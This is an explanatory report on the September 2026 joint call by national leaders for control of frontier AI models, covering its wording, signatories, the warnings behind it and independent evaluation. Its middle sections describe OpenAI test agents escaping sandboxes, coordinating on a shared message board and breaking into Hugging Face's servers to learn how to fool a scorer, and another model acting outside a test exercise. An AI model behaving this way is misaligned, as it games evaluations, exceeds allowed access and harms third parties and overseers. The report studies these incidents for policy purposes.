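# The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI models, published by the Dutch government

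## What was published in September 2026

Twenty-one national leaders and foreign ministers and the President of the European Commission issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement on the most powerful AI systems, on 21 September 2026. They ask AI companies to test these systems before release and to let qualified outsiders examine them. They ask governments to agree on common standards and to tell one another about serious safety incidents, and they ask the member states of the United Nations to look into creating an international institution for AI. The statement is shorter than 300 words and does not change any country's law.

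A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, program, analyse data and operate other software, whereas older systems usually did one job. Few companies can build a frontier model. On the day the call came out, Norway's minister of digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave this as a reason for political action, arguing that a few companies in a few countries lead the research while the consequences are global (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, NRK).

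### The launch and the Dutch publication

The initiative came from Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland. Støre had been sounding out other governments for some days. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that by 16 September he was in close contact with colleagues abroad and ready to discuss AI at the UN. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they made. He recruited Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, by text message. Støre said Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada was in, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* in The Wall Street Journal (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

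Støre and Stubb published the text on Monday 21 September, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of state and government speak in New York each year. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

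The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed the call, and the Dutch government published the text on its website on 22 September, a day after the launch. On the technology news site The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, introduced it as a joint statement that the government had released that day. The call was not a Dutch initiative, although someone who read only the headline, which is accurate, could think it was.

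On 17 September, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that Jetten wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international AI rules, and that the Netherlands would hold talks with like-minded partners on the sidelines of the General Assembly. Since Jetten had plans of his own, the Norwegians and Finns probably didn't need to do much to persuade the Dutch government.

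### The text, in order

The English version of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on Finnish President Stubb's official site begins with the benefits of AI for people's lives, science and the economy. The leaders then write that the rapid development of frontier models endangers safety and security unless it is properly managed.

In support, the leaders point out that capable AI systems have recently got round the safeguards on tests, exploited weaknesses in software and broken into real-world systems. They name no company or incident, though many readers that month would have thought of the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The leaders add that leading scientists and executives are themselves warning that development could outrun the ability to manage its risks.

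The leaders conclude from this that industry, governments and society must act now, but that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. This condition probably mattered for getting signatures outside the rich world. The presidents of Kenya and Moldova signed at the launch, and governments in their position have reason to fear that "control" will mean the countries with the technology keep it.

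The leaders then state two principles. AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and people must develop and use it in line with international law. The second principle adds no new rule, since states already have to obey the law of armed conflict, the human rights treaties they have joined and the UN Charter, whatever tools they use. The leaders also welcome "recently launched initiatives" on the risks of frontier technologies, without naming any, and then make three demands.

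They want companies to have transparent safety protocols, which in practice means open rules for how a developer checks a model and what it does with the results. The protocols should include mandatory pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before anyone puts it to use. The protocols should also include independent evaluation by people who do not work for the developer, and who have the right qualifications and "sufficient access" to judge the risks.

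According to the call, governments and regional organisations (for example, the European Union) should further develop and coordinate common standards. They should be more open, particularly by sharing reports of serious safety incidents, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm. They should also ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. This gives them responsibility for addressing the gap between countries, a concern raised earlier.

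The most ambitious demand, which is also the most cautiously worded, is that UN member states build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Verification means checking that another party keeps an agreement. Capability thresholds are levels of ability, such as being able to help build weapons, at which extra duties begin.

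The leaders use the strongest word in their list, "mandatory", for testing by companies, but no company signed the call. They use the weakest, "explore", for what states should do, including their own. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can adopt a rule that it will test every model, but it can drop the rule when a competitor gets ahead. Testing would be mandatory in the ordinary sense only if a legislature required it, yet the leaders address this demand to companies and do not tell governments to pass such a law.

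### A political statement that binds nobody

The September call can be described as a diplomatic statement, the label that the Dutch government's website gives to the government's later text on the same subject, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Negotiators normally show that they intend to make a treaty by writing "shall", adding clauses on ratification and entry into force, and naming someone to keep the signed original. The call has none of these features. The national leaders who signed it are presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers, who can all commit their states to a treaty, but the call contains no obligations for them to accept.

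The leaders also set no deadline, assigned no money and gave no office the job of following up. A year earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), dated 22 September, had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. The serving leaders' own governments would have had to meet any deadline they set, unlike the former heads of state and Nobel laureates who backed the 2025 call. A signatory of the 2026 call that now does nothing breaks no rule, and no other state could take it to court.

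On the evening of the launch, NRK's interviewer asked Micaelsen what a call like this changes. He replied, roughly, "You may well ask," and said that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has. A statement like this can show which governments share a view and give their officials wording to start from in later negotiations. Parliaments and journalists can also hold a prime minister to it.

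Several news reports made the call sound firmer than it is. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story, said the leaders urged "binding" safety measures. This is a defensible account of what they want, since mandatory testing would have to bind someone, but the call itself created no binding measure. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) said in its headline that they sought a UN-backed body, when they had asked only that states explore the idea. NTB's summary, which NRK printed, differed most from the call. It said the new institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits, whereas in the English text the states meet when AI capabilities cross a threshold.

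Some of the extra firmness came from the initiators. In the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have international bodies able to set standards, follow their verification and convene states. He did not use the word "explore", and he probably wanted to go further than some of the 22 signatories would accept.

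### What the wording leaves open

The leaders define none of their terms. That is normal in a text of this length, and the vagueness is part of the reason a Norwegian prime minister and an Emirati foreign minister could both sign it. But somebody will have to decide what each term means before any of the demands can work.

The signatories did not choose between three existing ways of defining a "frontier" model. The Finnish release describes frontier models as the very most advanced, and the Center on International Cooperation, a policy institute at New York University, similarly refers to the most advanced models currently available. Under this definition, a model at the frontier in September 2026 will no longer qualify a year later, even though it will be just as able to help someone break into a hospital's computers. Policy researchers therefore often include danger in the definition,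 so that a model counts if its abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. However, nobody knows whether a model meets that definition until somebody has tested it, and the definition was meant to determine which models need testing. Legislators have tended to use something they can count instead, such as the amount of computation a developer used in training.

"Sufficient access" is just as vague. It could mean that an outside evaluator can type questions into a finished product like any customer, or that the developer gives the evaluator access to the model's internals, its training records and the staff who built it. What an evaluator can find depends heavily on the kind of access. The leaders do not say who judges whether it is sufficient, and if the developer does, the word would hardly constrain it.

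Governments could also interpret "serious safety incident" and "capability threshold" differently. If one government counts near misses and its neighbour counts only deaths and destroyed property, their shared reports will be of little use. A capability threshold needs a level and a test that shows when a model has reached it, and the call supplies neither.

### Control, pacing and pause

The word "control" in the title has two meanings in the call. When Støre said at the launch that the world must get better control of the most advanced models, he meant society's control over the technology and the companies that make it, through rules, inspections and political decisions. When the leaders write that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, they mean something closer to people being able to give a running system instructions that it follows, watch what it does, and correct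 or stop it.

These can come apart. A company whose engineers could shut down their model at any moment would have it under human control even if no government knew that the model existed. In the opposite case a government might license and inspect every model on its territory while the engineers remained unable to predict whether a given model would obey them. The demands in the call mostly concern society's hold over the companies. They bear on the control of running systems indirectly, in so far as tests and outside evaluators bring failures to light. (Technical researchers also use "AI control" in a narrower sense, for safeguards meant to hold even when a model is trying to get around them. Nothing in the call suggests that the leaders had this in mind.)

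Control in either sense is different from pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. A pause goes further and stops some part of the work, typically the training of more capable models, for a fixed period or until developers meet certain conditions. The call asks for neither pacing nor a pause. This is a little odd, because the leaders describe a race between the pace of development and the ability to manage its risks, and slowing development is one way to change the outcome. All three of their demands would strengthen the ability to manage risks, but none would slow development directly. Testing might delay a release, and a meeting of states might end in an agreement to slow down, but the leaders do not say that a model that fails its tests must stay off the market, or that a crossed threshold should lead to anything beyond the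 meeting.

The two initiators put the matter differently when they spoke for themselves. Støre came close to calling for pacing, saying in the press releases that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a speed at which people keep control. Stubb listed three options and chose cooperation. In the Norwegian version quoted by NRK, the alternatives were to compete or to brake development, while the Finnish version had "withdraw" in place of "brake development". He therefore chose cooperation over slowing down only in the Norwegian version. The difference matters because the heads of several large AI companies had spoken in favour of slowing down in the weeks before.

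Outside observers also blurred the line between the call and other statements made that week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed "calls for pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" from world leaders at the UN. The call includes coordination and capacity-building but not pacing, which may have come up in speeches that week.

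### Who signed

The launch list has 22 names. Two come from Finland, since both Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed, and one belongs to Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries:

- Eight members of the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain.
- Four other countries in Europe or on its edge: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye.
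- Eight from further away: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, and the others through a president or a head of government. No one from Latin America signed. Von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission, the EU's executive, and not on behalf of the 19 member states whose leaders had not signed. The larger absences were the United States and China, and Stanciuc's list of missing AI powers on 22 September also included the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India.

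Press reports gave a different total. On 22 September Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) gave the same number. The simpler explanation is that someone removed von der Leyen from the 22 names and counted the remaining 21 people as 21 countries, which counts Finland twice, though a new country may have joined overnight. The Finnish release, from the office of one of the initiators, gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the names.

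The leaders left the statement open for others to endorse, and a list of 24 September adds Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania. France is notable because it is a permanent member of the Security Council and was one of the powers absent two days before. Zeff and colleagues reported that its president, Emmanuel Macron, had been discussing AI regulation with Carney around the time Støre was collecting signatures. The same list omits Denmark and Bahrain, which were both there at the launch. This is weak evidence that they withdrew, since a clerical error would explain it equally well. The list has 22 countries as published, or 24 if Denmark and Bahrain are included.

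By early November the number had grown again. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026), a report of 2 November from the Slovak news agency TASR, put it at about 30 countries, less than a sixth of the UN's 193 member states. The report mentioned Norway, Canada, South Africa and several EU members but did not give a full list. The Norwegian government's page "International call for enhanced control of AI development" is the place to look for the names.

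## The incidents and warnings behind the call

The leaders' argument for acting now depends on two claims, that AI systems have recently carried out break-ins and that people in the field have issued warnings. Both claims are accurate. Outsiders could read logs and transcripts of the break-ins, but the warnings are forecasts and cannot be checked in the same way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

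In early July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models worked as agents, meaning they could carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each step. To pass an exercise, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left off many of the safeguards it puts on its products to find out what the models could do.

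The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some exercises had no solution. Agents stuck on them found they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service, which became a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, agents got onto the internet, found login credentials left exposed there, and combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They then turned to OpenAI's own research network. An OpenAI alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face.

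Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly admitted its part, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform.

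Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

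The first reports gave the motive as theft. Fortune (2026) wrote on 22 July that the models had meant to steal the answers to their test. METR reached a different conclusion, which is stranger. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, so they had little need of an answer key. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the whole operation did nothing for the agents' scores. (OpenAI's own account gives more weight to agents looking up solutions online, so the two reports don't agree entirely.)

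The investigators inferred the agents' motive from their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. This is the best available evidence of why the agents acted as they did, but a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour.

The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed to seven questions and could redact anything that was not public. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that some of its wording decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting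 outsiders in. METR says a thorough inquiry would require researchers to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, as The Decoder reported.

The leaders wrote of AI systems in the plural, and they could have cited more than one case. OpenAI's agents also broke into a cloud application run by another company's customer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that its models had also got out of test environments, in incidents its chief executive describes as similar but less severe.

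### What the case shows about control

OpenAI failed for at least a week to keep its AI under human direction, oversight and control, as the call demands. Its agents did things nobody had asked them to do. In some of their written reasoning, they identified the attack as unauthorised before going ahead with it. The company's alarm went off eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by then the agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network.

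Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, says that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July did not understand what the team's finding meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

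It is less clear that the agents were uncontrollable. OpenAI later repeated some of the tests with the instructions and software that surround its public products, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company also found that its monitoring system, which checks chains of thought for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. If this is right, OpenAI had working safeguards and didn't switch them on, which is a failure of management as much as of technology. But METR's team did not check OpenAI's findings, and the company had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so they could be expected to catch it now. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents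 become more capable.

The case ought to worry a government because hundreds of agents, for the sake of a test score, did what would be a serious crime if people had done it, and their developer learned of it late. It does not show AI systems trying to free themselves from people or to harm them, and the damage was small. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, noted that the agents rarely seemed to be aiming to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive a scoring program. Some agents refused to take part when they came across the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

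The call's demand for pre-deployment testing is also a poor fit for this case. The break-in happened during testing, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in. Testing a model's hacking ability is also dangerous if the developer has removed the safeguards and the sandbox leaks. The demand that governments share reports of serious incidents fits better. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, admitted in September that the company still had no formal policy for reporting such incidents publicly.

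OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Some American state legislators reacted the same way in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026).

### Warnings from inside the companies

In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then build more capable AI systems, which would do the same, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

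The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July that the statement did not call for any company to slow down at that point. The signatories explained that a company would not do so alone because each company, and each country, is under intense pressure from its competitors. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told the magazine that agreement among the staff of such bitter rivals was striking.

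A later copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,386 names. It also includes a comment from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

In September individual researchers went further. On the 6th Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) Two days later Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the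 next decade at more than 10%.

That figure was reported worldwide, but it is a personal estimate. Hubinger has no data from which to calculate the probability of human extinction, and another expert could reasonably give a very different number. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. That statement is better evidence than his estimate, because he heads the relevant team and knows what plans the company has.

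In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. The agents there did little damage, he argued, but a more capable group that was just as badly aligned could do a great deal. He feared that within six to twelve months (March to September 2027) such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

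He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

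Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting model training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within two days. Altman promised the same access for evaluators. Hassabis thought the direction was right but wanted to revisit parts of the plan. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was less enthusiastic. He supported independent evaluation, but said that companies also had to spread the benefits of AI faster and that a handful of entities must not control it.

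### From the warnings to the call

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk to humanity, and a spokeswoman for his office cited the Hugging Face incident, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. In an open letter a week later, he welcomed Amodei's proposal but called self-regulation by the companies "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026).

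Türk wanted the countries that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do and make companies examine the effects on human rights. He also asked all UN member states to work together through multilateral institutions. Much of this reappears in the call a week later. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that the letter went to countries as well as AI developers, so the signatories' governments presumably received it. The drafters may not have worked from it, since many people were making similar proposals by mid-September. Türk was firmer than the leaders, because he told governments to impose duties on companies.

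In the interview that Digi.no published on 16 September, Støre said he found it very thought-provoking that three heads of the largest American AI companies were now warning about developments in their own businesses. The article named Amodei, Altman and Musk and quoted Hubinger's estimate. It also described the employees' statement as an appeal to slow down, which goes beyond what the employees had asked for. Støre did not mention Hugging Face in his printed remarks.

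Støre said governments would have stepped in if the companies had been arms makers, and this comparison explains a good deal about the call. It treats a producer's admission as enough reason to act, before anyone has proved that the danger is real. That is sensible when the producer knows the product best and the possible harm is very large. The comparison is weaker as a guide to what a government can do. States license arms companies, control their exports and buy most of what they make. The companies Støre was worried about are American, and Norway has no such power over them. Norway was left with diplomacy, and the call appeared nine days after Amodei's essay.

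At the launch, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen again presented the initiative alongside the executives' warnings. Stubb said more broadly that AI would matter more than any other technology in human history. The public record contains much less about what persuaded the other signatories. The warnings alone did not persuade every government. The US treasury secretary ruled out a pause, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the talk of slowing down fearmongering.

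The call also makes the incident and the warnings look more separate than they are. Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons, and Türk drew on both the incident and the insiders. Treating the employees, the executives and the UN's human rights chief as three independent witnesses therefore means counting some of the same evidence several times.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

An obvious reason to distrust these warnings is that they can benefit the companies that make them. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a company that asks for regulation may hope to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this case against Amodei, pointing out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf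 argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because governments would make its competitors do the testing and auditing it already does.

Karpf was also doubtful about evaluators with desks inside the company. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He predicted that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will sooner or later apply for jobs at the company.

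Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement of the hack was more publicity than an admission of fault.

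The strongest answer to doubts about the break-in is that outsiders documented it. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI did and in more depth. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' accounts at the end of July. METR and Redwood then read the transcripts. Someone who distrusts METR can discount its findings about motive, which rest on material that OpenAI supplied, but Hugging Face itself reported that an AI system broke in. The details also reflect poorly on OpenAI, which missed warnings for weeks and says it has put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

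This reply does not apply to the forecasts, because outsiders can confirm that 700 agents attacked a company in July but not that a swarm will be able to take over the internet next year. Coxon gave up his job over his warning, which suggests that he meant it, but he could still be wrong. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from people without a stake in the answer, though it does not show that the forecasts are wrong. The independent evaluation that the call demands would help supply that evidence.

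Karpf does not claim that the danger is invented. He believes that Amodei means what he writes, and he agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He objects that the industry would end up policing itself. Türk, who welcomed Amodei's plan, had told the Human Rights Council that "delay only benefits the massive tech companies" (Katanich, 2026). Both men's arguments support government control of frontier AI. They count against the call only where it leaves the companies to set up their own testing.

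## Mandatory testing and independent evaluation

The leaders want companies to write safety protocols that include mandatory testing. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they do not specify whether companies would impose this requirement on their own staff or legislatures would impose it on companies.

By February 2025, at least eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published their own policies on severe risks, according to METR's *Updates*, the evaluator's list of its publications. A company can adopt such a policy in weeks, without waiting for a legislature, but it can also rewrite the policy later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop by itself if it could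 not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He may be right, but a rule that a company can drop when it needs flexibility is not mandatory in practice.

A legal duty to test models is harder to drop than a voluntary commitment, but it takes longer to create. The legislature has to specify which models the duty covers, which tests count, who is qualified to run them and what happens after a bad result. Without rules on bad results, a company could test a model, find it dangerous, release it anyway and still comply with the testing law. If the law prescribes specific tests, they may be out of date within a year.

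### How a developer tests a model

Testers usually start by checking whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. They often switch off the model's safeguards for these tests, because a refusal shows little about what the model can do.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute ran the exercise 43 times, with Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking turned off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of the runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute published a report on this in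 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Any government that wants mandatory testing will also need testers with good containment.

Ability tests also stop showing the limits of a model's abilities once it solves nearly all the exercises. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached this point by February 2026. The company's judgement that its models could not take over research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

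Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, which may be quite different from what it can do. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way around its release in July. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes tests for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Apollo compared the model with its pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models.

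Safeguard tests then check whether the protections work. Testers try to persuade a model to answer requests it should refuse, get past the filters on its answers or do something harmful without setting off the developer's monitoring. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found several new weaknesses.

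The developer has to turn all of this into a written judgement of the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The chapter on misalignment presents an argument with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act unnoticed, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but that does not make the evaluation independent. The format does let an outsider challenge a particular step in the argument, which would be difficult with a page of test scores.

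As of late 2026, the developer decides whether to release a model. Outside testers can publish their findings but cannot stop a release. METR published its findings on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day the Dutch government published the call.

### What an evaluator gets to see

The leaders want evaluators to have "sufficient access". In practice there are roughly five levels, and companies sometimes mix them:

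- **The public product.** The evaluator uses the model like any customer, after release and with every safeguard on.
- **The model before release.** OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5 they examined long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and hacking. The developer may also remove safeguards or show the evaluator the raw chain of thought.
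- **Internal documents.** For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic handed over drafts with and without redactions, answered questions in writing and made staff available for interviews.
- **Selected access inside the company.** The evaluator works on the premises with the models, training records and employees that the company has agreed to.
- **Access like an employee's.** The evaluator has a company computer, uses the internal tools and can follow up a lead without asking for each document.

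The first two levels let an evaluator judge a model but not the company that runs it. Someone with access only to the model cannot find out whether the monitoring covers every computer it runs on, or whether anybody reads the alarms. Problems with the alarms and the people reading them were a large part of what went wrong at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face.

More access doesn't make up for a poor evaluator. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are especially hard to repeat at higher levels of access, since a second evaluator needs the same access to check the work.

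### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei had promised employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive it. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR may publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

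In November METR released its first large study made with this kind of access, which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

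The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason for a company worried about the speed of AI development, but withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

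Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, shows what METR gained from its access by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Nothing in the public version was false, but a government official who read only that version would have been less concerned than the evidence justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

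A month before the team's access was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges wrote that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also argued that METR is too close to the companies, since some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and it works in a research centre that houses some of them. Accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

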